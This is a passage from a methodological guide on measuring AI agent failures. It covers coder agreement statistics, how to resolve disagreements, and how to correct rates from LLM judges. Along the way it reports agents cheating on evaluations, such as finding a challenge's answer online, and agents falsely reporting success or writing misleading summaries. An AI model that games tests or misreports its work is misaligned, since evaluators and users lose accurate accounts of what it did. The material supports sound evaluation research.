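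*Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026) checked an automatic classifier against an annotator's labels for 30 transcripts, ten from each of three models. Only six cases were positive, so the paper rightly gives an overall kappa of 0.61 and no figures for individual failure types.

Few teams have time to code the larger samples. At the 20 to 24 minutes per transcript that Barke and colleagues' annotators needed, 1,570 transcripts would take each coder more than 500 hours. A faster approach is to search for likely cases, mix them with other transcripts and hide from the coders which are which. For its blind check, *Guardrails as Scapegoats* mixed all 16 responses that the judge model had labeled as false appeals to safety with 16 others. The annotator confirmed 15 of the 16 that the model had labeled.

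A kappa from such a mixture doesn't apply to ordinary transcripts. Suppose two coders each catch 80% of the true cases and wrongly mark 5% of the other transcripts, and that their mistakes are independent. If half the transcripts contain the failure, their kappa will be 0.58. If only 1% do, it will be 0.10, because most of their marks will be false alarms. The search may also miss the least obvious cases, which coders would probably disagree about most. A team that uses this method should also code a random sample and report the two results separately.

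### Approving a label and choosing one

Another way to save time is to have one person or a model propose the labels and ask reviewers to accept or reject them. In *Beyond Fault Localization*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) used both this method and independent coding. They studied agents that diagnose outages in online services built from many small programs (microservices). The codes describe ways the agents mishandle evidence, such as never comparing the data with a healthy period or treating missing data as a sign of health.

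For the acceptance review, two reviewers separately judged 180 failure annotations. They gave the same verdict 97.2% of the time, but kappa was only 0.53. These two figures fit only one set of counts:

| | Number of annotations |
|---|---|
| Both reviewers accepted | 172 |
| Only one reviewer accepted | 5 |
| Both reviewers rejected | 3 |

Both reviewers accepted nearly every annotation, so chance alone would produce about 94% agreement. They agreed on only three of the eight annotations that at least one of them rejected.

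In the other check, two of the authors independently coded 154 failed transcripts and assigned identical sets of codes to 144 of them (93.5%). This is lower than 97.2% but is much stronger evidence of agreement, because the codebook has at least ten codes and several of them are common. Two coders marking each code at random, at the rates in the published results, would have produced identical sets for fewer than 3% of the transcripts. The main weakness is that the same two authors had written the codebook together from failed transcripts, so they knew more about the codes than a new coder would. A third person with only the codebook would have been a better test.

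Reviewing existing labels and coding from a blank form measure different things. If Ana and another reviewer saw the date-bug transcript with Ben's single label, "skipped check", both would probably accept it, since the agent did skip a test. Their agreement would be perfect, even though Ana would have marked two more failures on a blank form. Reviewers may also accept a label when a neighboring code would fit equally well.

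*ATBench* (2026), a collection of agent transcripts for testing safety evaluators, compared independent coders' labels with labels that had already passed an audit. Three graduate students with a background in agent safety labeled 50 unsafe transcripts using the complete definitions. On average, they matched the audited label for the type of failure 67.3% of the time, compared with about 85% for the source of the risk and for the resulting harm. *ATBench* attributes the difference to failure categories that are close in meaning. The comparison doesn't measure how often the students agreed with one another, but it suggests that a new coder would choose a different failure label from the audited one about a third of the time.

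Acceptance review is still an easy way to catch obvious mistakes. But researchers should report the result as an approval rate, because readers will otherwise mistake it for agreement between independent coders.

### How high is high enough?

Researchers often judge agreement by one of two rules of thumb. Krippendorff recommends relying on data with an alpha of at least 0.800, and drawing only tentative conclusions when it is between 0.667 and 0.800. Landis and Koch's scale for kappa is more generous:

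| κ | Landis and Koch's description |
|---|---|
| Below 0 | Poor |
| 0 to 0.20 | Slight |
| 0.21 to 0.40 | Fair |
| 0.41 to 0.60 | Moderate |
| 0.61 to 0.80 | Substantial |
| 0.81 to 1 | Almost perfect |

Landis and Koch called these divisions arbitrary. The two rules can give very different impressions of the same result. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* reports a pooled kappa of 0.66 between two rounds of human labeling with 18 failure codes. On Landis and Koch's scale this is "substantial" agreement, but it falls just short of Krippendorff's minimum for tentative conclusions. Twelve of the 18 codes passed the researchers' own cutoff of 0.5.

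A team should apply its chosen cutoff to each code separately. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2025) reports a kappa for each failure code, based on two experts who labeled the same 330 cases. The average was 0.76, but kappa was 0.88 for discussions in which a wrong consensus suppressed a correct minority view and 0.65 for reasoning distorted by deference to authority. By Krippendorff's standard, the first code is reliable, but the second is not reliable enough to support even tentative conclusions.

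The team should also look at the interval around each value. Three of the four categories in *Repair or Resample?* have a kappa above 0.667, but only the interval for unresolved runtime problems lies entirely above 0.667.

Even with these precautions, no single cutoff suits every use. Suppose the same two coders, who catch 80% of true cases and wrongly mark 5% of the rest, label runs from two models. If a failure really occurs in 30% of model A's runs and 20% of model B's, either coder would on average report 27.5% and 20%, which understates the gap but correctly shows that A is worse. Their kappa across an equal mix of both models' runs would be 0.58, which is below both of Krippendorff's limits. Given enough runs, the labels would be good enough to rank these two models, but not to find every run in which an agent deleted a user's files, because each coder would miss a fifth of them.

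Coders can also bias a comparison between models even when their kappa is high. Suppose Ana and Ben code the same 100 transcripts. They both mark a failure in 45 of them, neither marks it in another 45, and only Ben marks it in the last ten. Their kappa is 0.80, which meets Krippendorff's stricter limit, but Ben reports the failure in 55% of transcripts and Ana in 45%. If Ana then codes all of model A's runs and Ben codes all of model B's, two models that behave identically will seem to differ by ten percentage points. The team can prevent this by dividing each model's transcripts randomly between the coders.

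A better way to set a threshold is to start from the decision the labels will inform. If a team plans to act on a difference of five percentage points between models, it needs to know whether coder error could produce or hide a difference that large. The team should set the threshold before coding starts, because after spending hundreds of hours on the labels, it can find almost any kappa acceptable.

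### The objection that agreement is the wrong aim

Some qualitative researchers think that testing reliability is a mistake. The psychologists Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke, who developed a widely used method called reflexive thematic analysis, regard coding as interpretation. In their view, researchers develop codes by working closely with the material, helped by their own knowledge and perspective, rather than finding codes that are already there. Two people who code the same interview differently may both have understood it well. If they agree, that may show only that they were trained to read it the same way. Braun and Clarke also worry that pursuing agreement favors superficial codes, since people agree most easily about what is obvious.

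This last worry applies to AI failures too, since Fei and colleagues found failures of reasoning harder to agree on. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* moved unreliable codes into "others", so readers lost the separate rates for those failures, whether or not the failures mattered. A team that keeps only its most reliable codes could count syntax errors precisely and learn nothing about misleading reports.

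Whether a team needs agreement between coders depends on what it claims. A researcher who argues that one agent's closing message would mislead its user doesn't need a second coder, because they can quote the message and explain their reasoning, and readers can judge the argument for themselves. But a team that publishes a table in which model A misleads users in 20% of runs and model B in 12% is reporting a measurement and implying that the difference comes from the models. If another careful coder with the same codebook would have reversed the order, the table doesn't support that conclusion.

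Braun and Clarke's point about training is also a good reason to make the test stricter. Coders may agree because of long discussions with each other, so the team should recruit new coders who weren't part of those discussions and give them only the codebook and the practice transcripts. If the new coders can't agree on a failure that still seems important, the team can describe it with quoted examples and leave it out of the table of rates.

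## Deciding what to do when coders disagree

After the reliability test, a team still has transcripts that its coders labeled differently, and it has to turn those labels into one rate per code. The team should find out why the coders disagreed before it chooses a rule for settling the labels. Voting works well when one coder has made a mistake, but it can hide a vague codebook or an incomplete transcript.

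### Five sources of disagreement

Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, give three reasons people disagree about whether an AI system's output is safe. They may misunderstand the task or carry it out badly, the written policy may be unclear, or they may hold different values. Coders of agent transcripts can also disagree because the transcript is incomplete or an event is ambiguous even under a clear rule.

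| Source | How it shows in the labels | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | A coder changes their own label on a second reading, and such changes are scattered across transcripts | Correct the label, and shorten coding sessions if slips are common |
| Unclear codebook | Coders repeat their own labels, and the disagreements cluster on one code or one kind of event | Rewrite the rule, recode, and test it on new transcripts |
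| Missing information | Coders say they are unsure, and they agree more once they see fuller logs | Get the logs, or allow "can't tell" as an answer |
| Real ambiguity | Many coders split or waver on the same transcript, despite a clear rule and full logs | Keep the votes |
| Different values or expertise | A coder leans the same way on many transcripts, even after the team has clarified the rule | Decide openly whose standard applies, or report the groups separately |

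*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) divides labeling error into the difficulty of the item, the stable tendencies of the annotator, and passing lapses from things like fatigue. These sources are easier to separate if coders label some transcripts twice, a few weeks apart. If Ana marks "repeats steps" on her first reading of a transcript and leaves it blank on her second, one of the two labels is probably a slip. If she marks it both times and Ben leaves it blank both times, they are applying different standards.

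A failure can look ambiguous only because its log is missing information. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 184 failures from Who&When, an earlier collection whose logs record what each agent wrote but omit the instructions and messages it received. They judged that in at least 21% of the cases a developer couldn't reliably work out the cause of the failure from these logs. When they reran one system to recover the missing inputs, most of the ambiguity disappeared. Coders who voted on a label using only the original logs would have been guessing.

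Differences in values are the hardest cause of disagreement to recognize, because they make a coder lean consistently in one direction, and misreading a rule can do the same. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists separately rated 360 AI-written replies to invented messages about mental health. They used the same eight-factor rubric, but their reliability was only 0.09 to 0.30 on the intraclass correlation, a measure for numerical ratings on which 1 is perfect and 0.40 is a common minimum for acceptable reliability. They disagreed most about replies concerning suicide and self-harm. Some consistently scored higher than others, by as much as 1.69 points on a five-point scale.

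In interviews, the psychiatrists described different clinical outlooks that prioritized safety, keeping the person engaged, or cultural context. This is good evidence that training and a shared rubric don't guarantee agreement. But three raters are too few to show whether psychiatrists fall into distinct groups or just have individual habits. Oesterling and colleagues also warn that people often can't report accurately how they reached a decision, so the outlooks may partly be explanations the psychiatrists formed afterwards.

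To find out whether a disagreement is about wording or values, the team can clarify the rule and have the coders label new transcripts. If the coders then agree, the wording was probably the problem. If a coder understands the rule and still thinks it is wrong, the disagreement is about values. Ben's objection to counting one bad decision twice may be an example. Oesterling and colleagues note that the two are often hard to separate, because clarifying a policy can require choosing between values. The team can still make that choice, but it should tell readers what it chose.

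### What disagreement can reveal

Researchers in language processing have studied disagreement for years, mostly with short texts. *Truth Is a Lie* (Aroyo and Welty, 2015) reports on crowd workers who were asked which medical relation a sentence expressed between two terms. One sentence called antibiotics the first-line treatment for typhus, and every worker chose "treats". Another described how, when antibiotics were scarce, people used DDT against the insects that carry typhus. Workers split between "treats" and "prevents", and the sentence doesn't clearly express either. Aroyo and Welty concluded that the split was useful information about the sentence.

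They also argue that detailed guidelines can raise agreement without improving the labels. One set of guidelines required annotators to treat geographic relations as fixed, so a sentence about Monica Lewinsky getting away from the capital counted as saying that she was located there. Similarly, coders applying a strict definition of "repeats steps" could agree with each other and still count sensible reruns as failures.

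Even the medical experts agreed with one another on only 30% of the sentences. They sometimes marked a relation because they knew it was true, although the sentence didn't state it. A programmer coding agent transcripts could likewise mark a failure based on their own knowledge of a software library, without evidence in the transcript.

These examples don't show how much disagreement comes from carelessness. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, tested this on a larger scale. They showed each of 500 sentence pairs to 50 people and asked how likely the second sentence was to be true if the first was. People answered on a sliding scale from "definitely not true" to "definitely true". After removing unreliable raters and pairs with too few ratings, they had 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each.

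For each pair, they set aside ten ratings and fitted two statistical models to the rest. One model had a single peak, as if everyone were aiming at the same true answer and missing by random amounts. The other could have several peaks, as if people had settled on different answers. If the extra peaks had come from noise, they should have made the model worse at predicting the ten ratings set aside. The extra peaks rarely made the predictions worse and clearly improved them for some pairs, although one peak was enough for most. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, summarizes the result as plausible variation in at least 20% of the data.

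Plank calls differences between plausible labels "human label variation" and distinguishes them from errors such as lapses of attention. She recommends publishing every annotator's labels, because a single combined label hides the variation. Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026) reviewed annotation research from 2020 to 2025 and similarly criticize the habit of treating disagreement as technical noise.

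If disagreement were only noise, an annotator's earlier labels would be little help in predicting how that person differs from others. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that tested this kind of prediction. Fifteen teams submitted predictions for up to four datasets, which covered sarcasm, irony, paraphrases and inferences between sentences. One task was to predict how the votes on each item would divide, and the other was to predict each annotator's label. The three best systems predicted the individual labels first and then added them up to get the division of votes.

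The winning system improved greatly when it saw examples of an annotator's earlier labels, while demographic information made almost no difference. It still got 28.9% of individual labels wrong on irony, compared with 31.6% for a baseline that always guessed the most frequent label. It beat the baseline by more on sarcasm, with an average error of 15.6% of the rating scale against 23.9%. This suggests that annotators have stable habits, but it doesn't show that the habits are defensible, because a coder who always misreads the same rule is also predictable.

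Demographic differences seem to matter more in DICES, a collection of safety ratings published in 2023. Its raters came from varied demographic groups, but its creators didn't systematically look for cases likely to divide them, as *PluriHarms* (2026) notes. Jafari and colleagues cite its finding that demographic factors predicted disagreement about safety. Oesterling and colleagues used the DICES ratings to fit a simple model of each rater, which uses the concepts in a text, such as weapons or drugs, to predict whether that rater will call it unsafe. They found that demographic groups weighted safety concerns differently, which a majority vote would have hidden. This is compatible with the competition result, since two groups can differ on average even if group membership is a poor predictor of any one person's ratings.

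A team with enough labels from each coder could use the same method on failure codes. The model might show, for example, that Ana marks "repeats steps" whenever a command appears twice, while Ben marks it only when the agent has already learned that the command won't work. The team would then know which sentence of the codebook to rewrite, without relying on the coders' accounts of their reasoning.

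### How much of it is plain error?

The best evidence that much label variation is error comes from annotators who rejected their own labels. In *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024), four annotators decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. They could give an item several labels, and they explained each label in one sentence. At least a month later, they saw all the labels and explanations, including their own, without names and judged whether each explanation made sense for its label.

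Weber-Genzel and colleagues report that on 188 of 500 items (37.6%), at least one annotator rejected their own earlier answer in a second round. In one item, a text said that newspaper inserts might cost as little as five or six cents each, and the annotators had to decide whether it followed that the inserts could cost as much as $5. One annotator had said yes, but in the second round all four rejected that answer, including the person who gave it.

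Krippendorff's alpha, calculated with MASI distance, was 0.35 for the original labels. It rose to 0.50 when labels rejected by their own annotators were removed, and to 0.69 when only labels accepted by at least two of the other three annotators were kept. Taken at face value, these figures suggest that much of the original disagreement was error.

These figures probably overstate how much of the disagreement came from error. The stricter count, which treats a label as wrong only if nobody who gave it still stood by it, is lower, at 129 of the 878 distinct labels, or about 15%. Removing labels that other annotators reject also tends to raise agreement, whether or not the labels were mistakes. Some annotators may have changed their minds because they read someone else's persuasive explanation. The items also came from a collection chosen for low agreement, so the error rate could be quite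 different on ordinary material.

Chew and colleagues analyzed the same data using two definitions of error. When they counted departures from the consensus as errors, whether a label was an error depended more on the item than on the annotator. It depended heavily on the annotator, and hardly at all on the item, when they instead counted labels that the annotator later rejected. The estimate is rough because there were only four annotators, but it suggests that "self-identified error" partly measures how self-critical a person is.

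Even so, a team should not assume that its coders' disagreements are meaningful. It can copy the second round with little effort by waiting some weeks, showing coders the disputed labels and reasons without names, and asking which ones they still accept. If coders withdraw a label they gave, the team has little reason to keep it as a valid point of view. In *VariErr NLI*, such withdrawals reduced the average number of labels per item from about 1.8 to 1.5, so much of the variation remained.

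### Who caused the failure, and when?

Some teams want to know which component of an AI system caused a failure and at which step. Chen and colleagues labeled both in 220 failed runs, defining the decisive step as the earliest point when failure became inevitable. Three annotators with at least a year's experience building and debugging such systems made the first judgments independently. Alpha was 0.72 for the responsible component and 0.64 for the decisive step. By Krippendorff's standard, the first figure is high enough for tentative conclusions and the second falls just short.

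The lower figure makes sense, because finding the decisive step requires judging whether the system could still have recovered. Suppose one agent invents a fact and a second agent, whose job is to check facts, misses it. Chen and colleagues blame the second agent, because the run could have been saved until then. A coder who thought the checker had a narrower job would blame the first agent and choose the earlier step. Chen and colleagues say they divided the runs evenly among the annotators but do not report how many runs more than one person labeled, so it is unclear how much data the two alphas are based on.

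The annotators then met to discuss every run that any of them had marked as uncertain, and they continued until they all agreed on each one. Finally, they checked some of one another's labels and discussed any inconsistencies. All the final labels were unanimous.

That unanimity is almost no evidence of reliability, because the annotators couldn't finish until they agreed. Another group might discuss the same runs and unanimously reach different answers. Discussion may well improve labels, since people can point out evidence that others missed. But to measure the reliability of the final labels, the team would have to compare them with labels from a second group that went through the whole procedure separately.

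In *Repair or Resample?*, a fourth annotator could overrule the three whose Fleiss' kappa on the primary category was 0.62. This annotator read each run together with their labels and evidence, and could choose any answer. The next table compares complete answers, which include all the categories, the primary one and the place where the failure occurred:

| The three independent answers | Runs | The fourth annotator's decision |
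|---|---|---|
| All the same | 210 | Kept 187 and changed 23 |
| Two the same | 214 | Chose the majority's answer in 124, the minority's in 48 and a new one in 42 |
| All different | 112 | Chose one of the three in 77 and a new one in 35 |

The fourth annotator disagreed with the majority in 90 of the 214 runs that had a majority but were not unanimous. In 100 of the 536 runs, the final answer matched none of the original three. Some of these changes may have been small, since adding a single category counts as a new answer.

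However, the effect on one category was large. *Repair or Resample?* reports that the fourth annotator added 86 marks for agents that repeat themselves or stall, none of which the other annotators had made. About 30% of the 288 marks for this category in the final dataset therefore rest on one person's judgment. That person had more evidence than the others and may have been right, but the kappa covers only the first three annotators, so it doesn't measure whether another adjudicator would have added the same marks.

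### Four ways to settle a label

A majority vote is cheap and removes scattered slips. It works poorly when a failure is hard to notice, because most coders may miss it. The union of labels, which records a code if anybody marked it, has the opposite weakness. This table shows what three coders would record if their mistakes were independent:

| | One coder | Majority of three | Union of three |
|---|---|---|---|
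| Obvious failure that each coder catches 80% of the time | 80% | 90% | 99% |
| Subtle failure that each coder catches 40% of the time | 40% | 35% | 78% |
| No failure, but each coder marks one 5% of the time | 5% | 1% | 14% |

For the subtle failure, voting is worse than using one coder. Taking the union of the coders' labels finds about twice as many cases, but it also marks 14% of the clean transcripts, and that figure rises with more coders. The union is therefore good for finding possible cases of a rare and dangerous failure for someone to check, but poor for estimating how often the failure happens.

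When coders can assign several codes to the same failure, voting on each code separately can also produce a set that no coder chose. If three coders mark {A, B}, {B, C} and {A, C}, each code gets two of three votes, so the majority label is {A, B, C}. Voting on whole sets avoids this, but in this example no set has a majority.

Expert adjudication makes most sense when one answer is right and the expert is better placed to find it, perhaps because they know the software or can see more logs. The adjudicator should record a reason for each decision and shouldn't know which model produced the transcript. If the coders disagree about values, an adjudicator can only choose one side. That may be necessary for a product with a fixed policy, but the published rate then reflects the policy and shouldn't be described as a consensus.

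The last option is to keep the vote distribution, which records, for example, that three out of five coders marked the code. The average share of votes over all transcripts estimates the rate that a randomly chosen coder would report. Keeping the distribution preserves real differences of opinion, but also errors. If every coder misses a fifth of the failures, the average will also leave out a fifth of them.

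A team that keeps every coder's vote needs many coders per transcript only if it wants to know how opinion divides on a particular transcript. Aroyo and Welty needed about 15 workers per sentence before the distribution of answers stabilized. A few coders per transcript can give a good estimate of the average over hundreds of transcripts, because the chance variation in who coded each one largely cancels out.

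### How the rule can reverse a ranking

The rule for combining coders' votes can decide which model looks worse. Suppose five coders look for misleading reports in 100 failed transcripts from each of two models. 60 of model A's transcripts get three votes each, 40 of model B's get all five, and the rest get none. Model A looks worse under a majority rule, with 60 misleading reports to model B's 40, but model B looks worse if the coders must be unanimous, with 40 to model A's zero.

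| Rule | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Union | 60% | 40% |
| Majority vote | 60% | 40% |
| Average share of votes | 36% | 40% |
| All five must agree | 0% | 40% |

The averages are 60 × 3/5 = 36 for model A and 40 × 5/5 = 40 for model B. The same labels therefore make model A look much worse than model B under majority vote but slightly better under the average.

Which result is more accurate depends on why the coders disagreed. If model A's reports really are misleading and two coders keep missing the evidence, 60% is the better figure. If the reports are ambiguous, 36% better describes how often a reader would find them misleading. An adjudicator reviewing the disputed transcripts could reach any figure from 0% to 60% for model A, and would rank it as worse only if they upheld more than 40 of the 60 cases.

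The majority figure is also less stable than it looks. Suppose that 60% of all possible coders would mark each of model A's 60 disputed transcripts. A new panel of five would then have about a 68% chance of reaching a majority for marking each one, so its majority rate for model A would be around 41%, almost the same as for model B. The expected average would still be 36%.

The team should also check whether the same three coders voted yes every time. If they did, the split probably comes from two readings of the codebook or two sets of values, and model A's rate depends on who is on the panel. Replacing one of the three with someone who holds the other view would cut A's majority rate from 60% to zero. The team should then decide what the code is meant to cover, rewrite the rule and recode both models' transcripts.

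If the coders remain split, the table should show both the majority rate and the average share of votes, and the team should release each coder's labels so that readers can combine them by a different rule. The team could then report that model B produced more reports that all the coders found misleading, and that model A produced more that divided them. It would not have good grounds to claim that either model misleads users more often.

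## Having a language model apply the codebook

Ana and Ben could label a few hundred transcripts in a month of full-time work, but a large evaluation can produce tens of thousands. Many teams therefore give the codebook to a judge model and use human labels to check its work. The judge will make mistakes too, and the team needs to know how often it makes each kind before publishing a rate.

### How the pipeline works

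A typical pipeline has five steps:

1. The team puts the codebook into the judge's prompt, with examples of what counts and what doesn't.
2. It adds one transcript with numbered steps, plus any facts the judge needs, such as whether the agent completed the task.
3. The judge returns a yes or no for every code. For each yes, it gives a quotation and a step number.
4. A simple program rejects any quotation that doesn't appear in the transcript.
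5. The team compares the judge's labels with human labels on held-out transcripts, meaning ones it didn't use for writing the prompt or choosing the examples.

Searching for keywords would take less compute, but it can miss cases because agents can describe the same behavior in many ways. In *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) searched for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" to find out how often agents refused to continue with a cybersecurity test. The search found a few cases, but reading the transcripts revealed clear refusals that contained no obvious keyword.

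The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, built a language-model judge to find agents that had cheated on its tests (*Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*, 2025). Each benchmark has its own list of known ways to cheat, with examples of what does and doesn't count, and an "other" code for anything new. The prompt contains this list, the transcript, the agent's score and the intended solution. Three different models review each transcript. For every code they apply, they give a justification, the relevant message numbers and a confidence from 1 to 10. CAISI averages the confidences and reports cases where the average is at least 5.

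If a reviewer that finds nothing counts as 0, then confidences of 9, 8 and 0 average 5.7 and pass the cutoff, while 10, 0 and 0 average 3.3 and don't. Averaging therefore removes many mistakes that only one model makes, but not mistakes that all three share. A confidence of 5 doesn't mean a 50% chance of cheating. To find out how many real cases a cutoff loses and how many false alarms it lets through, researchers have to compare the results with human labels.

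CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends starting with "overzealous" reviewer models that flag too much, because people can discard false alarms but won't see the cases a cautious reviewer misses. Cases where the reviewer models disagreed helped CAISI find unclear rules in the instructions. The models also had trouble telling whether an agent had completed its task, and they improved once the prompt included this information.

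CAISI published only a partial check against human judgment. Its human reviewers confirmed every reported case of successful cheating, such as three in which GPT-5 found the answer to a security challenge online. This is good evidence that the published cases are real, but CAISI warns that the tool may have missed others, and the review doesn't show how many. CAISI also describes human review only of successful cheating, so the charts of failed attempts, such as guessing an answer, may contain false alarms.

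To estimate how many cases the tool missed, people would have to read a random sample of the transcripts it did not flag. If they read 300 and found no cheating, they could be 95% confident that it occurs in fewer than about 1% of such transcripts. In a collection of 5,000, the tool could still have missed up to about 50 cases.

### Real quotations can support false claims

Requiring quotations makes a judge's labels easier to check, but a genuine quotation may not support the label. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 20,574 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents. They had GPT-5.4 read each session and record episodes in which the agent departed from what the developer had asked for or meant. They instructed the model to provide quotations and leave out doubtful cases. In a second pass, the model checked whether the quotations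 in each of the 29,896 resulting records supported the claim, and it kept only 53.9% of the records.

Some of the rejected records were criticisms of agent behavior that the developer had never objected to. Others relied on things the log couldn't show. About 36% of the rejected records were claims that an agent hadn't done something, although it might have done it outside the visible chat.

Two experts checked 200 of the surviving records. Every quotation was genuine, and 93% of the records described a real episode. When Tang and colleagues removed the definitions of eight kinds of unsupported claim from the second-pass instructions, the share of records kept in a test rose from 56% to 74%, and 27 of the 30 newly kept records they read were false positives.

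The prompt can also change what a judge counts as a failure. Pitre and colleagues used one prompt for failed debates and another, which concealed the outcome, for successful ones. Communication errors appeared in 34.6% of the successes and 18.4% of the failures. They attribute this mostly to minor problems that the judge flagged only with the second prompt. A team that compares two groups of transcripts should therefore use the same prompt for both.

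A model can label the same data differently when given two nearly identical prompts. Pitre and colleagues twice had a model check 304 debates for premature consensus, using almost the same definition each time. The two runs agreed on 81.2% of the debates (κ = 0.62).

### What MAST's figures imply for a rare code

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, used OpenAI's o1 model to apply MAST's 14 codes to 1,642 transcripts. They tested the judge against held-out human labels, with and without labeled examples in its prompt:

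| | Without examples | With examples |
|---|---|---|
| κ | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| Accuracy | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Recall | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Precision | 0.68 | 0.83 |

Recall is the share of people's marks that the judge also made, and precision is the share of the judge's marks that people also made. Examples improved all four figures. The 94% accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, because most codes don't apply to most transcripts.

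The table doesn't include specificity, which is the share of the codes people left blank that the judge also left blank. It can be worked out from the other figures. Let π be the share of yes-or-no decisions on which people said yes. With examples, the judge missed 23% of these, or 0.23π. It correctly marked 0.77π. Since those were 83.3% of all its marks, it must also have wrongly marked 0.77π × (1/0.833 − 1) = 0.154π. An accuracy of 94% means that the two kinds of mistake add up to 6% of decisions:

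0.23π + 0.154π = 0.06, so π = 0.156

People therefore marked about 16% of the decisions. The judge wrongly marked 2.4% of all decisions (0.154 × 0.156), or 2.9% of those that people had left blank, so its specificity was about 97%. Without examples, the same calculation gives a specificity of about 94%, so the examples roughly halved the false alarm rate.

These numbers also give the published κ of 0.77 when all the decisions are pooled in one table, so this κ is probably inflated by pooling too.

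A specificity of 97% is less reassuring when a failure is rare. Suppose a failure occurs in 20 of 1,000 transcripts, or 2%. With the same error rates, the judge would correctly flag about 15 of the 20 and wrongly flag about 28 of the other 980 (2.9%). The measured rate would be 4.3%, more than twice the true rate, and only about 35% of the flags would be correct.

| True rate | Rate the judge reports | Share of its flags that are right |
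|---|---|---|
| 30% | 25.1% | 92% |
| 15.6% | 14.4% | 83% |
| 5% | 6.6% | 59% |
| 2% | 4.3% | 35% |
| 0.5% | 3.2% | 12% |

With these error rates, the judge underestimates the frequency of failures that occur in more than about 11% of transcripts and overestimates the frequency of rarer ones. It also makes rare failures look closer in frequency than they are. A failure that occurs in 2% of transcripts is four times as common as one that occurs in 0.5%, but it appears only about a third more common.

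This calculation assumes that the judge has the same recall and specificity on every code, which is almost certainly false. The published shares of MAST's 14 failure modes add up to 100%, so they are shares of all the judge's marks. Withholding information from another agent accounts for 0.85% of those marks. If the judge made about two marks per transcript, as it did on the test labels, it marked this failure in about 1.7% of transcripts. At the average specificity, false alarms alone would produce 2.9%, so the judge probably makes fewer false alarms than average on this code and more on others. Cemri and colleagues also warn that a judge may confuse failures with similar symptoms.

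The team would therefore need separate error rates for each code, and MAST's roughly 20 human-labeled transcripts are too few to provide them. Even if all of them had been available for the test, they would contain only around 44 human marks, or about three per code. The overall recall of 77% would have a 95% interval of roughly 63% to 87%, and the recall estimates for most individual codes would be very imprecise.

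### Correcting the judge's rate

If a team knows the judge's recall and specificity for a code, it can correct the reported rate. Let θ be the true rate, *r* the recall and *s* the specificity. The judge's flags consist of the real cases it finds and the clean transcripts it wrongly flags, so its reported rate *p* is:

*p* = *r*θ + (1 − *s*)(1 − θ)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) rearranges this to find the true rate:

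θ = (*p* + *s* − 1) / (*r* + *s* − 1)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978. For the example above, it gives (0.0434 + 0.9714 − 1) / (0.77 + 0.9714 − 1) = 0.0148/0.7414, or about 2%, which is the true rate.

The correction is exact when the error rates are known, but a team has to estimate them from human labels. For rare failures, a small error in the estimated specificity can change the corrected rate substantially. If the team estimated specificity at 96%, the same formula would give a true rate of 0.5%; at 98% it would give 3.1%, and at 95% it would give a negative rate. Estimating a specificity of about 97% to within one percentage point takes roughly 1,070 transcripts that people have confirmed to be free of the failure.

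The problem gets worse as the failure gets rarer. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) considers policy-violating content that makes up 0.1% of a collection. A judge that finds 90% of this content but also wrongly flags 0.1% of the acceptable content would overstate the rate of violations by 90%.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a confidence interval for the corrected rate that includes the uncertainty in recall and specificity. If the judge codes 1,000 transcripts, and the team estimates its error rates from 500 clean transcripts and 50 that contain the failure, the 95% interval for the 2% example would run from 0 to almost 5%. Reporting the corrected 2% alone would be misleading. The paper also shows how to shorten the interval by labeling more of whichever kind of transcript contributes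 more uncertainty. For rare failures, that is usually the clean ones.

Prediction-powered inference is another way to correct the rate. People label a random sample of the transcripts, and the judge labels every transcript. The team calculates how much higher the judge's rate is than the human rate on the sample, then subtracts that difference from the judge's rate on the other transcripts. Suppose people find a failure in 2.5% of the sample, while the judge flags it in 5.0% of the sample and 4.3% of the other transcripts. The judge's rate is 2.5 points too high on the sample, so the corrected rate is 4.3 − 2.5 = 1.8%.

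A refined version called PPI++ chooses how much weight to give the judge. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) writes it as:

θ = human rate on the sample + λ × (judge's rate on the rest − judge's rate on the sample)

Setting λ = 1 gives the calculation above, and setting λ = 0 uses only the human labels. PPI++ chooses λ to make the estimate as precise as possible, so a poor judge gets little weight. The Rogan–Gladen estimator doesn't reduce the weight of a poor judge. When recall and specificity add up to only slightly more than 1, it divides by a number close to zero, and its estimates become very unstable.

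Prediction-powered inference needs human labels from the same mix of transcripts as the rate it corrects. Lee and colleagues show that it can be biased when the mix changes, even if the judge's recall and specificity stay the same. In MAST's figures, for example, the judge's rate was 1.2 points too low on the test labels, where people marked 15.6% of decisions. Adding 1.2 points to the judge's 4.3% for the rare code would give 5.5%, even further from the true 2%. The Rogan–Gladen estimator handles this change correctly, because it doesn't assume that the failure is equally common in both sets.

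### When the judge errs differently on different models

Neither method gives a reliable comparison between models if the team applies the same correction to all of them and the judge makes different mistakes on each. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* notes that reusing error rates across models assumes the judge behaves the same way on all of them. That assumption may well fail for a code like "false report of success". The judge might catch a model that writes "all tests pass" when they don't, but miss the same failure in another model's long, carefully worded summary.

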